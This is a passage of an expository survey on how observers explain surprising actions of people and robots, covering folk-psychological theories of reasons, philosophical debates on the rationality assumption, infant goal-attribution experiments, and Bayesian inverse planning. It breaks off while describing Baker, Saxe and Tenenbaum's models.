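# Explaining Surprising Actions of Autonomous Agents by the Goals and Preconditions That Justify Them

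## Surprising actions and the reasons people give for them

An autonomous agent is anything that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a household robot, or a program that runs errands on a computer. A *surprising action* is one that an observer did not expect, given what they believe about the agent and its situation. When observers ask why the agent did it, the answer usually mentions something the agent wanted or something it had to do first, and often that is enough to remove the surprise. Philosophers study such answers as reasons for action. Psychologists call them *folk explanations*, meaning everyday explanations of behaviour in terms of what an agent wants, believes and values. AI researchers have been building programs that can give them since at least the 1990s.

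Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, but he takes care not to hit other cars or lose control on turns. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so speed mattered more than courtesy or traffic law. This accounts for both his reckless driving and the care he took, whereas drunkenness, which an onlooker might have suspected, would not account for the care.

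A duller case comes from the kitchen. Someone tells a household robot to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes straight to the dishwasher and leaves the cups where they are. No emergency has come up. The dishwasher door is shut, and no cup can go in until it is open. (How odd the trip looks also depends on how much extra travel it costs.)

Both explanations give the observer missing information, and an observer who had known about the appendix or the door would have had little to ask about. The driver points to a *justifying goal*, a goal at least as important as the one his action set back. The robot's trip, by contrast, serves the goal its owner gave it, and the explanation for the order of events is a *precondition*, a condition that must hold before an action can be carried out.

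### Reasons and what lies behind them

Social psychologists long classified everyday explanations of behaviour as being about either the person or the situation. The driver's explanation fits both categories. "He thought his friend was dying" is about him, since it reports his thought, and also about the situation, since the thought concerns an appendix. Malle (2003) offered a different theory in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson call it the folk-conceptual theory and say that people have several distinct modes of explanation, each with its own features.

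The most familiar way to explain an intentional action is to give the agent's *reasons*. Knobe and Malle use the example of Jessie, who punishes her son because he broke a window. The broken window is her reason because she could have reasoned from it to the punishment. Reasons can be beliefs, desires or valuings. Jessie believes that her son broke the window. She may also want him to be more careful with a ball, which is a desire. If she grounds him because she would rather do that than shout, the explanation cites a *valuing*, here a stated preference for one available option over another.

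Someone who knows Jessie might instead say that she punished her son because she is a tyrant. This may be true, but as Knobe and Malle point out, Jessie would never have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son", and she was probably not aware of the trait when she decided. The trait is part of the *causal history of her reasons*, which means that it helps explain why she had those reasons but is not one of them. Emotions and bodily states can also be part of this history.

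*Enabling factors* explain how the agent managed to do what she set out to do. An example is "Jessie kept her son indoors all weekend because she had two days off work." The days off made the punishment possible, but they were not her reason for it. The explanation presupposes that she wanted to punish him.

The same modes of explanation apply to the robot. "It went to the dishwasher because the door was shut and had to be open" is a reason explanation, which cites the considerations for which the agent acted. A causal history explanation might be that its designers gave it a habit of preparing containers before it handles objects. The robot's map of the kitchen is an enabling factor, since it let the robot find the dishwasher. All of these could be true, but a puzzled owner would probably find only the reason relevant.

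Researchers disagree about whether people explain puzzling actions by the agent's reasons or by the agent's character. Korman and Malle (2016), in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, noticed that neither side had studied the right cases. Research on traits had examined which traits people ascribe to a person, not how they explain what the person did. Research on mental states had examined ordinary behaviour, where people already know the script and can infer the motives from it. Korman and Malle therefore asked participants to explain puzzling actions in their own words, and coded the answers for mental states, traits and other background causes. Across four studies, with three sets of stimuli and two subpopulations, mental states were by far the most common explanation. This is good evidence about the form people's explanations take, but it does not show whether people identified the right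 mental states.

*How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) offers one alternative to Malle's scheme. It uses seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, and assumes that people guess at different causes for different types of behaviour. The disagreement matters to psychologists, but it matters less for surprising actions, since both schemes distinguish an agent's goals from its dispositions.

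### Goals, beliefs, preconditions and the question asked

Most reason explanations leave something out. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, sets out the standard way of filling the gap, which is to reconstruct a want and a belief. "He turned the key to start the motor" mentions neither, but the listener supplies both: he wanted the motor to start, and he believed that turning the key would start it. "He left the meeting because it was 8:00" gives only a time, and here too the listener can work out that he wanted to be somewhere else by about then and thought he had to leave to get there. (Alston goes on to dispute the usual view that the want and belief are prior causes of the action, which is a separate matter.)

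A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about or preserve. Planning programs often store goals as logical expressions that a state of the world either satisfies or does not, while game-playing systems tend to use numeric functions that score how good a state is. Langley remarks that both help with explanation, since a goal gives a chain of actions a definite end point and a numeric function shows the trade-offs in the plan. The driver's story seems to need both an end point, the hospital, and a ranking that puts reaching it above obeying traffic laws.

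A *belief* is whatever the agent takes to be true, whether or not it is. Reason explanations depend on the agent's beliefs. If the robot had wrongly registered the dishwasher door as shut, it would have made the same trip, and "it believed that the door was shut" would explain the trip just as well.

Alston distinguishes actions that bring about what the agent wants, such as turning the key, from actions that only put the agent in a position to get it, such as opening the refrigerator to get some beer. Actions that meet a precondition are of the second kind, and one may be needed before another. The robot must be at the dishwasher before it can open the door, and the door must be open before a cup can go in. The trip to the dishwasher is therefore two steps away from the loading it serves, and someone who sees only the trip sees a robot moving away from its job.

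A *contrastive question* has the form "why this rather than that?", and the unchosen alternative is called the *foil*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences. One of its main findings is that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other. The right answer depends on the foil. If someone asks "Why did it go to the dishwasher rather than to the table?", the answer is the shut door. If they ask why it didn't go to the sink instead, the answer is the owner's instruction, because the door doesn't explain that choice.

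A *BDI agent* is a program built from explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). People ordinarily explain actions in almost the same words, which makes such an agent a convenient test case. When it reports that it had a certain goal, the report can be checked against an entry in its memory.

### Making sense of an action, defending it, excusing it

An answer to "why did you do that?" can make the action understandable, show that it was right, or excuse someone for a wrong one. The driver's answer might do any of these, depending on the facts, and it is easy to confuse them.

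Philosophers distinguish between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) explains a *normative reason* as a consideration that favours an action and a *motivating reason* as one for which somebody acts. Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister may be motivated by the profits of her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which are not a normative reason for the tax.

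The terms do not match Malle's exactly. In the strict philosophical usage, a motivating reason is a consideration, such as that the friend may die, and the goal of saving the friend is not itself a reason, whereas Malle counts desires as reasons too. The difference matters little in practice, because a driver who says "to save my friend's life" has also told his listener what danger he believed there was.

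Giving the agent's motivating reason is enough to make an action intelligible, even if the reason is a terrible one. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, and infidelity would hardly be a reason to kill her if she had, so no normative reason supports the killing, but the audience still understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a third kind of reason, the *explanatory reason*. Othello's motive is the supposed infidelity, but since there was none, the explanation of his act is the fact that he believes in it. By contrast, a man in an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn turns on radios out of a brute disposition to do so and sees nothing to be said for it. We can predict his behaviour perfectly well, but it is much less clear that he acts for a reason at all.

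Showing that an action was right takes more than making it intelligible, because normative reasons compete. A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment it would cause is a reason not to. Whether one ought to tell it depends on which reason outweighs the other. The traffic laws and the safety of everyone on the sidewalk are reasons against what the driver did, and his defence works only if a life in danger outweighs them by anyone's standards, not just his own. A getaway driver also puts speed above the law, and his goal explains running the red lights equally well, but nobody would accept it as a defence. The phrase "at least as important" in the definition of a justifying goal therefore leaves open to whom the goal must be important. The agent's own ranking makes the action intelligible, but showing that it was right requires a ranking that the listener has reason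 to accept.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* follows J. L. Austin in distinguishing justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an action claims that it was right, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong and pleads, say, ignorance or mistake. Suppose a host serves his guests a cake without knowing it is poisoned. He has an excuse if he could not have been expected to know. He would have a justification if the guests were psychopaths out to do his family mortal harm, but he would himself be justified only if he knew this and acted on it.

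If the driver's passenger turns out to have had indigestion, philosophers disagree about whether the drive was justified. Objectivists hold that reasons depend on the facts alone, so the drive was wrong and the driver at best excusable. Perspectivists hold that what someone has reason to do depends partly on what he knows or reasonably believes, so the drive may have been justified. They can argue that people constantly act without all the facts, often quite rationally. Objectivists reply that this shows the driver to be rational or blameless but doesn't make his action right. On either view, anyone judging the driver has to ask how good his grounds were for thinking that his friend was dying. "I believed it was an emergency" makes the driving intelligible even if those grounds were poor, so an explanation can account for what happened and still fail as a defence.

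### Why people ask agents for such explanations

The more independently an agent acts, the more people want it to explain itself. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) imagine a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a player whose computer-controlled ally blocks the way, and a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal to pursue another. None of them saw the agent plan, and each has to decide whether to trust it with the next job. The paper concentrates on agents that receive instructions, work with little or no supervision and explain their actions afterwards, as in a military debriefing. People will want such an agent to tell them what alternatives it considered, where events differed from its plan and how it adapted, using familiar beliefs, goals and activities. Miller cites a related argument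 by de Graaf and Malle that because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for one another.

Langley calls an agent's ability to give the reasons for its activities on request *explainable agency*. While it plans and acts, the agent must record the options it weighed and why it preferred one of them, and index these records so that it can retrieve them when questioned later. It must then select only what is relevant to the question. Langley does not accept a plausible story made up afterwards as a substitute for such a record, which rules out agents whose decision procedures nobody can interpret.

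The driver's case requires something further, because his explanation is almost entirely about norms: the laws and customs he broke, and the principle that saving a life comes before nearly everything else. Langley says that an agent has *normative agency* if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and *justified agency* if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. "As far as possible" matters here because the driver could not have followed every norm at once. An agent like him would have to work out which norm to give up and remember why.

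Langley hypothesizes that justified agency requires no additional mechanism, so an agent that can explain itself and follows norms will also be able to justify itself. He treats norms as one more kind of goal, so that "don't drive on the sidewalk" enters the plan, and later the explanation, in the same way as "reach the hospital". Langley admits that this could fail, because norms may differ from ordinary goals in ways that require richer explanations. He proposes to test the hypothesis by adding each ability separately to an existing agent, merging the two, and checking whether the combined system gives acceptable answers in settings such as simulated city driving.

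## Why observers assume that an agent is rational

The driver's explanation works only because his listener assumes that a man who wants his friend to live will do what he thinks will save the friend. This is the *rationality assumption*, that an agent picks actions that serve its goals well, given its beliefs. Without it, an observer could not infer any particular action from a want and a belief. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s over what entitles observers to make this assumption. We might discover that an agent is rational, in which case we could also discover that it is not. Or we might have to assume rationality before we can ascribe beliefs and wants to anyone.

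### Dray, Hempel and the historian's explanation

William Dray, a philosopher of history, argued against Carl Hempel's view that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the circumstances. Dray pointed out that historians rarely have such laws and explain people's actions well without them. They work out how the agent saw the situation and what he wanted, and then show that his action was appropriate given both. Dray called this *rational explanation*. The driver's story fits this pattern because it shows that driving that way was appropriate as he saw the situation. The explanation relies on a standard for judging actions, not a law about how people behave, so another driver who stops at every light is not a counterexample.

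Hempel replied that such an explanation is inadequate. If speeding was the thing to do, it follows that the driver had good reason to speed, but not that he sped. Someone else in his place might have panicked. To get from the reason to the action, Hempel added two premises: the driver was a rational agent at the time, and a rational agent in that kind of situation will almost always do the thing to do. These premises make rationality a fact about the driver's psychology, a set of dispositions he might have lacked, and give the explanation much the same form as the ones Dray wanted to avoid.

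Hempel seems right that a good reason doesn't explain an action unless the agent was disposed to respond to it, but his premise is hard to check. To judge whether the driver chose well given his goals and beliefs, an observer has to know what they were. The main evidence for them is what the driver did, interpreted on the assumption that he chose well.

### Charity and humanity

Donald Davidson thought that a circle of this kind was unavoidable, and asked how an interpreter could begin. He imagined an interpreter with no dictionary who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain. The interpreter could work out the sentence's meaning from the speaker's beliefs, or the beliefs from the meaning, but he knows neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's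 own standards. Then the sentence probably means that it is raining. This assumption is the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought that someone interpreting actions must likewise settle on wants and beliefs together, looking for a combination that makes sense of the agent as a whole.

The principle of charity lets an observer infer much of what an agent thinks, but not that any given action was sensible, since people can be wrong or foolish on particular occasions. Davidson held that we could never find someone to be thoroughly irrational. He thought that if no interpretation made most of a creature's beliefs true and coherent, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs. So for him rationality is a condition of interpretation, and no experiment could show that people in general lack it.

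Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that interpreters shouldn't try to make people right where they would naturally be wrong. For example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. He can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only man actually drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants Paul's beliefs to be true will say that Paul means the man in the garden. But Paul knows nothing about that man, and it is far more likely that he has a false belief about the one in front of him. Under Grandy's *principle of humanity*, interpreters should ascribe beliefs and wants that relate to one another and to the world as similarly as possible to the interpreters' own.

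Grandy's principle handles surprising actions better than the assumption that an agent's beliefs are true. When the robot wrongly registers the dishwasher door as shut, an observer who assumes true beliefs has to find some other purpose that would make its trip sensible. An observer who follows Grandy can attribute the mistake to the robot, since a person might have made it from the same angle. Grandy defended the principle on practical grounds, because we predict other people largely by using ourselves as a model. But this works only as far as the agent resembles the observer, which is a safer assumption for the driver than for the robot.

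### The intentional stance and its critics

Daniel Dennett was more interested in prediction than in translation. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves from the physics of the computer or the design of the software, but neither is any help during a game. Instead the player treats the program as a rational opponent, an approach Dennett called the *intentional stance*. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a player who leaves his queen undefended expects the program to take it.

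Dennett's observer also starts by assuming that the agent is rational, but the assumption is provisional, and he tests whether it predicts what the agent does. For Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than being something whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. When the strategy stops working, the observer can consider how the agent was designed and suspect a bug.

Stephen Stich objected that people are not nearly rational enough for Dennett's intentional stance. They hold inconsistent beliefs, and psychologists have documented systematic errors in people's reasoning about logic and probability. We still say what such people believe, and we often predict their mistakes. Stich and Dennett argued over a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer the wrong change. An ideally rational agent with the boy's knowledge of coins and prices wouldn't do that, so if the intentional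 stance requires ideal rationality, we can't use it to describe what the boy was thinking. Stich concluded that we ascribe beliefs to people according to how similar they are to us, including in the mistakes they make, which is close to Grandy's view.

Dennett answered that the intentional stance never required perfect rationality, and that when someone makes a mistake there may be no precise fact about what he believed at that moment. This is plausible for a slip in arithmetic but less convincing for errors that most people make in the same way, because these are regular enough to predict, and predicting them seems to require attributing beliefs to the people who make them.

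Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed the *simulation theory*, in which observers needn't rely on a principle of rationality. To predict what the driver will do, you imagine having his friend in your passenger seat and let your own decision-making run on those pretend beliefs and wants, without acting on the result. You then expect him to do what you would decide to do. Observers with the usual human biases will carry them into their predictions without knowing that they are biases, so Stich's irrational people are not a problem for the theory. Goldman pointed to a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two travellers miss their flights, one by half an hour and the other, whose plane left late, by five minutes. Nearly everyone says that the second man is more upset. It's hard to see how a principle of rationality could lead them to this answer, since both men have lost the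 same thing.

Stich and Shaun Nichols replied to simulation theorists that people are often surprised by what others do in psychology experiments. If observers predicted others' actions by running their own decision-making, they should get these cases right. Simulation theorists can say that the observers imagined the situation badly, but they could say this about any failed prediction. In any case, simulation still seems to rely on an assumption of rationality, though less directly. The observer assumes that the agent decides as he would, and he generally believes that his own decisions serve his goals.

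### When explaining by goals is legitimate

If a thing had beliefs whenever attributing them to it successfully predicted its behavior, a thermostat would have beliefs. It "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it, and closes the switch. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett defends explanation by beliefs and wants in general but aims to exclude the thermostat. A single mechanism, which closes the switch at 66 degrees and opens it at 70, accounts for everything the thermostat does. Since this description covers every case that a goal would explain, Bennett holds that it is false to say the thermostat has a goal.

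He contrasts this with an animal that gets food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. It isn't credible that a single mechanism connects all those cues to all those movements. The episodes are alike in that the animal had evidence each time that the movement would get it food. Bennett's *unity condition* is that an explanation by goals is legitimate only if it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. This is a matter of degree. If a simple causal link turned out to connect a fly's position to the movement of a chameleon's tongue, he thinks most of us would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop talking about what the chameleon wanted.

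Davidson took Bennett to mean that an agent could lose its beliefs when somebody discovered how it worked. Bennett answers that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that there is little intuitive reason to ascribe a goal if one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, but that a creature passes the test if it makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of cues.

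The condition is not enough by itself, because the mechanisms might have come together by accident. Bennett imagines Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. We can now say that Joe hates cities with ward systems, but that doesn't explain any of his hatreds or help us predict whether he will hate the next such city. In the same way, "it wants food" explains what an animal does only if it would have helped us predict something new, such as that the animal will go after that rabbit somehow. Bennett finds two grounds for such predictions. Evolution may have kept the mechanisms because they got the animal's ancestors food (or a designer may have built them in for that purpose), or the animal may be able to learn from experience what gets it food.

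By these standards, a kitchen machine that drives the same route every evening, whether the dishwasher door is open or shut, does not have the goal of loading the dishwasher. A robot that opens the door when it is shut, goes straight to the cups when it is open, and moves a chair that is in the way has a much better claim to having that goal, especially since its makers built it for the job. Whether an agent should be treated as having goals is then largely an empirical question, as Hempel thought. However, Bennett offers only necessary conditions and deliberately leaves aside whether beliefs and wants cause actions.

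He also wants observers to be sparing in how much thought they ascribe to an agent. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want the others to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may just want them to climb a tree. The first explanation, which ascribes more thought, is justified only if it alone accounts for all the occasions on which the monkey calls. Developmental psychologists have had much the same argument about infants.

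### Infants and the unnecessary detour

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the barrier and showed them two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. They looked longer at the jump, although the straight path should have surprised them more if they had been attending only to the movement.

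A control group had seen the same jump from the start, but with the barrier behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no such difference. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the result in both nine- and twelve-month-olds, across this study and a later one.

The 1995 title credits infants with Dennett's intentional stance, which involves ascribing beliefs and desires. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, two members of the team, Csibra and Gergely (1998), make the more modest claim that infants need to consider only the action, the state it leads to, and the physical constraints. The infant takes the end state as the goal if, and only if, the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching it under those constraints. Csibra and Gergely call this the *principle of rational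 action*, and they call interpreting actions by it the *teleological stance*. Someone who takes this stance can explain that a chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side" without adding that the chicken wanted to be there.

Observers need to attribute beliefs to an agent when the facts don't justify its action. Someone who acts on a false belief, or who is pretending, seems to be doing something pointless. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children learn to keep assuming that the agent is rational in such cases by imagining a fictional situation in which the action would make sense, and attributing it to the agent as a belief. An adult who hears that the driver's friend only had indigestion does the same when he says, "He must have thought it was his appendix."

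Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accept the data but argue that the experiment shows that infants ascribe goals, and that rationality plays no part in this. They say that a creature that takes the shortest path shows it can control its movements, which even young infants expect of anything with a goal. They also ask what infants would make of a circle that jumps higher than it needs to, or somersaults on the way over. Finally, they object that if only rational agents can have goals, an irrational agent with a goal cannot exist.

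The last objection has some force. Csibra and Gergely can allow for mistaken agents, since an action can be reasonable given a false belief, but it's harder to see how they would explain someone who knows the better way and takes the worse one. Csibra and Gergely have the stronger case on whether efficiency matters to infants. The control group repeatedly saw the circle take the same path to the same target, yet formed no expectation about its route. Premack and Premack concede that no theory predicts which paths will lead an infant to ascribe a goal.

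Later experiments also point to efficiency. In an experiment by Woodward and Sommerville, described by Csibra, twelve-month-olds watched a hand open one of two transparent boxes and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys between the boxes. Infants looked longer when the hand went back to the same box, which now held the other toy. When the toys had been in front of the boxes, so that touching and opening a box didn't help to get a toy, infants formed no particular expectation. Opening the box is a precondition for taking the toy, just as opening the dishwasher is for loading it, and infants seem to connect the two steps only when the first is needed for the second.

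Csibra's group showed twelve-month-olds a large ball chasing a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, and the large ball had to go around. The infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. Yet when the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball took the detour.

More recent work supports the basic finding. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour, and the Bayes factor of about 324 is strong evidence for the effect. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes an experiment in which six- to eight-month-olds looked longer at a reach that needlessly moved other objects aside than at an arm that curved around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological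 Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, found that even at four months, infants' pupils widened when they saw someone fed in an irrational way, but only when the scene gave them plenty of context.

### Copying an odd action

If infants expect others to act efficiently, they might also judge which actions are worth copying. Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested this in 2002. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free copied the head touch, against 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. The two groups had only 13 and 14 infants. The experimenters concluded that the blanket explained the odd action. When her hands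 were free and she still used her head, the infants may have thought that using it had some advantage.

Two of the three experimenters later criticized this reasoning. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that every infant in the original study also used a hand, typically first, so they already knew an easier way. If copying the head touch and not copying it both count as evidence that infants assume rationality, no result could have counted against the idea.

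Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offered a simpler explanation: the infants may have been looking at the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket instead of at her head. They tested 58 infants in four groups. The first two groups repeated the original result, with ten of 14 infants copying the head touch when the woman's hands were free and four of 14 when they were occupied. For the third group, she wore the blanket through a five-minute warm-up, during which she kicked a ball to the infant because she couldn't use her hands. This should have made it more obvious why she was using her head, yet 11 of 15 infants copied her. The fourth group saw her with her hands free but with two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction, and eight of 15 copied her. That rate is between those of the first two groups and not significantly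 different from either, so there is better evidence that getting used to the blanket increases copying than that adding a distraction reduces it.

Király and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy a strange action when they think someone is teaching it to them. They ran the lamp experiment with 69 infants. The woman made eye contact with some infants and called them by name, but ignored the others while she switched on the lamp. Whether her hands were free made a difference to copying only when she had communicated with the infant, even though infants looked at her for about as long in every condition. In a second experiment, she stopped just short of the lamp, which didn't light up, and infants were much less likely to copy her.

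Neither explanation easily accounts for both sets of results. If the blanket merely distracted infants, it should have done so whether or not the woman had spoken to them. If they were learning what she meant to teach, they should still have seen her occupied hands as the reason she used her head after the warm-up. Each group had around 15 infants, so some of these differences may not replicate in a larger study. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found that infants could copy a new action from memory but found no evidence of rational inference. The detour experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the copying experiments that infants assume agents are rational.

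Adults can also explain an action that seems to serve no purpose by inferring that the movement itself was the goal. This is how we understand dancing. Adena Schachner and Susan Carey showed in 2013 that adults make this inference when a movement is clearly intentional but is not an efficient way of achieving anything else. Adults did not make it when the movement was unintentional or was an efficient way of reaching something.

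So an observer who meets a puzzling action can change the belief he ascribes to the agent, as Csibra and Gergely describe, or he can change the goal, and he hardly ever has to conclude that the agent was irrational. This makes the assumption of rationality useful for finding explanations, but it also makes them very easy to find. Bennett's requirement that an explanation should have allowed a prediction gives some protection against explanations that come too easily. Someone who decides that the robot circles the kitchen because circling is its goal should expect it to do so again when there is nothing to load.

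### Extending the assumption to robots

In 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle compared how people explain the behaviour of humans and robots. They found that people use the same kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, but at somewhat different rates.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked whether a robot's looks affect this. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of a household robot. A third saw a Toyota machine with a single gripper arm, which scores about 10 out of 100 on a standard scale of human likeness. Another third saw Nao, a small humanoid that scores 46, and the rest saw Nadine, which looks very like a real woman and scores 97. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect from it. The researchers counted an explanation as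 anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as thinking, wanting or perceiving.

Most explanations were anthropomorphic for all three robots (64% for the Toyota machine, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). The correlation with human likeness was weak (0.18). The researchers describe the study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Only four of 1,800 answers mentioned feelings. People were more likely to mention scanning or sensors for the Toyota machine.

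Some of these figures depend on generous counting. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the empty fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire. Csibra and Gergely would say that neither answer needs to mention a mind, since the first gives a fact about the kitchen and the second an outcome. Such answers still suggest that people expect a robot's actions to make sense given its goals and surroundings. Fewer participants explained the robot's actions by its design, for example by saying it had been programmed to separate lights from darks.

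These results do not show that the participants believed the robots had minds. Kopecka and Such contrast them with an earlier study that asked people directly about robots' mental capacities and found that they ascribed such capacities only to robots that looked sufficiently human. They suggest that people may perceive a mind in a robot automatically and then deny it on reflection. Alternatively, the participants may have been responding to the description they had read, which introduced every robot as autonomous and able to explain itself.

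## How observers infer a goal from an action

Observers who assume that an agent is rational can work out what to expect from it under each goal it might have, then ask which of those goals would have led it to do what it did. This is called *inverse planning* because it reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. Observers can infer an agent's beliefs in the same way.

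Early AI programs inferred goals by comparing behaviour with stored scripts, or with rules about which actions a goal requires. Later programs used probabilities, but someone had to supply the probability of each action given each goal or estimate it from a large set of recorded behaviour. Inverse planning instead calculates these probabilities by assuming that the agent plans well, so it can handle situations that nobody has recorded. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand one another's actions.

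### Running a planner backwards

The observer begins with a list of goals the agent might have and a probability for each, based on what he knew before the agent acted. These probabilities are the *prior*. He also needs a model of the planner, which gives the probability of each action if the agent has a certain goal. The usual model makes better actions likelier:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

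The value of an action is how well the agent can expect to do, judged by that goal, if it takes the action. For an agent that wants to get somewhere quickly, this is minus the expected time for the rest of the journey. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, you compute the exponential for each available action and divide it by the sum of all the exponentials.

The number β (beta) determines how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. In the limit as β grows, the agent always takes the best action, or chooses at random among the best if several are equally good. Suppose the agent can take either a direct route or a detour that is two steps longer. It will take the detour half the time if β is 0, 27% of the time if β is 0.5, about 2% of the time if β is 2, and about once in 22,000 trips if β is 5.

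Bayes' rule then combines the planner with the prior:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each goal now that the observer has seen the action. This probability is high if the goal was plausible to begin with and would have made the action likely.

### A delivery robot turns away

Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor towards an office. At a junction, it turns away from the office. The observer thinks the robot may be delivering the parcel now, going to recharge first, or malfunctioning.

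| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the turn | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| Recharge first | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.76 |
| Fault | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

A robot on its way to the office would rarely turn here. The formula gives a probability of roughly 0.02 if β is 2 and the turn adds two steps. The charger is in the direction of the turn, so a robot that needs to recharge would very probably take it. A faulty robot might go in any of four directions, which is the β = 0 case. The products add up to 0.095, the probability of the turn before the observer saw it. Dividing each product by 0.095 gives the posterior.

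The observer initially thought delivery was about 11 times as likely as recharging. But the turn is 45 times as likely if the robot is going to recharge as it is if the robot is making its delivery, so recharging is now the better explanation by four to one. This result depends on how competent he thinks the robot is. If he thought its β was only 0.5 when delivering, the turn would have a probability of 0.27 under "deliver now", and, with the other figures unchanged, he would still be 76% sure that the robot was making its delivery.

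Suppose the observer does not know that the robot ever needs to recharge. With that row gone, the products are 0.018 and 0.005, and the posteriors are 0.78 for delivery and 0.22 for a fault. The probability of a fault is about four times what it was with the full list, although the robot's action is the same. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, even if none of them explains the action well.

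If the robot takes another step away from the office, and the probabilities for this step are the same as before, an observer with the full list will be 98% sure that it is recharging. An observer whose list lacks "recharge" will be 78% sure that it is broken.

The observer could allow for a missing goal by reserving 8% of his prior probability for "some goal I haven't thought of". If he assumes such a goal is equally likely to send the robot in any of the four directions, after one turn he will put 47% on the unknown goal, 42% on delivery and 12% on a fault. This is more sensible, but it doesn't tell him what the goal is. Someone could give him the missing goal by saying "it's gone to recharge".

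### How closely people's judgements match

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow these calculations. They begin with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, then runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next stop.

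The researchers built a model for each explanation. In the fixed-goal model, the agent has one destination, and any departure from the shortest path is noise. In the changing-goal model, the agent has a certain probability of switching destinations after each step. In the subgoal model, the agent may want to pass through some other place on the way. All three use the planner described above, with a penalty for every step until the agent arrives. For comparison, the researchers added a simple heuristic that uses only the latest move and treats whatever the agent moved towards as its goal.

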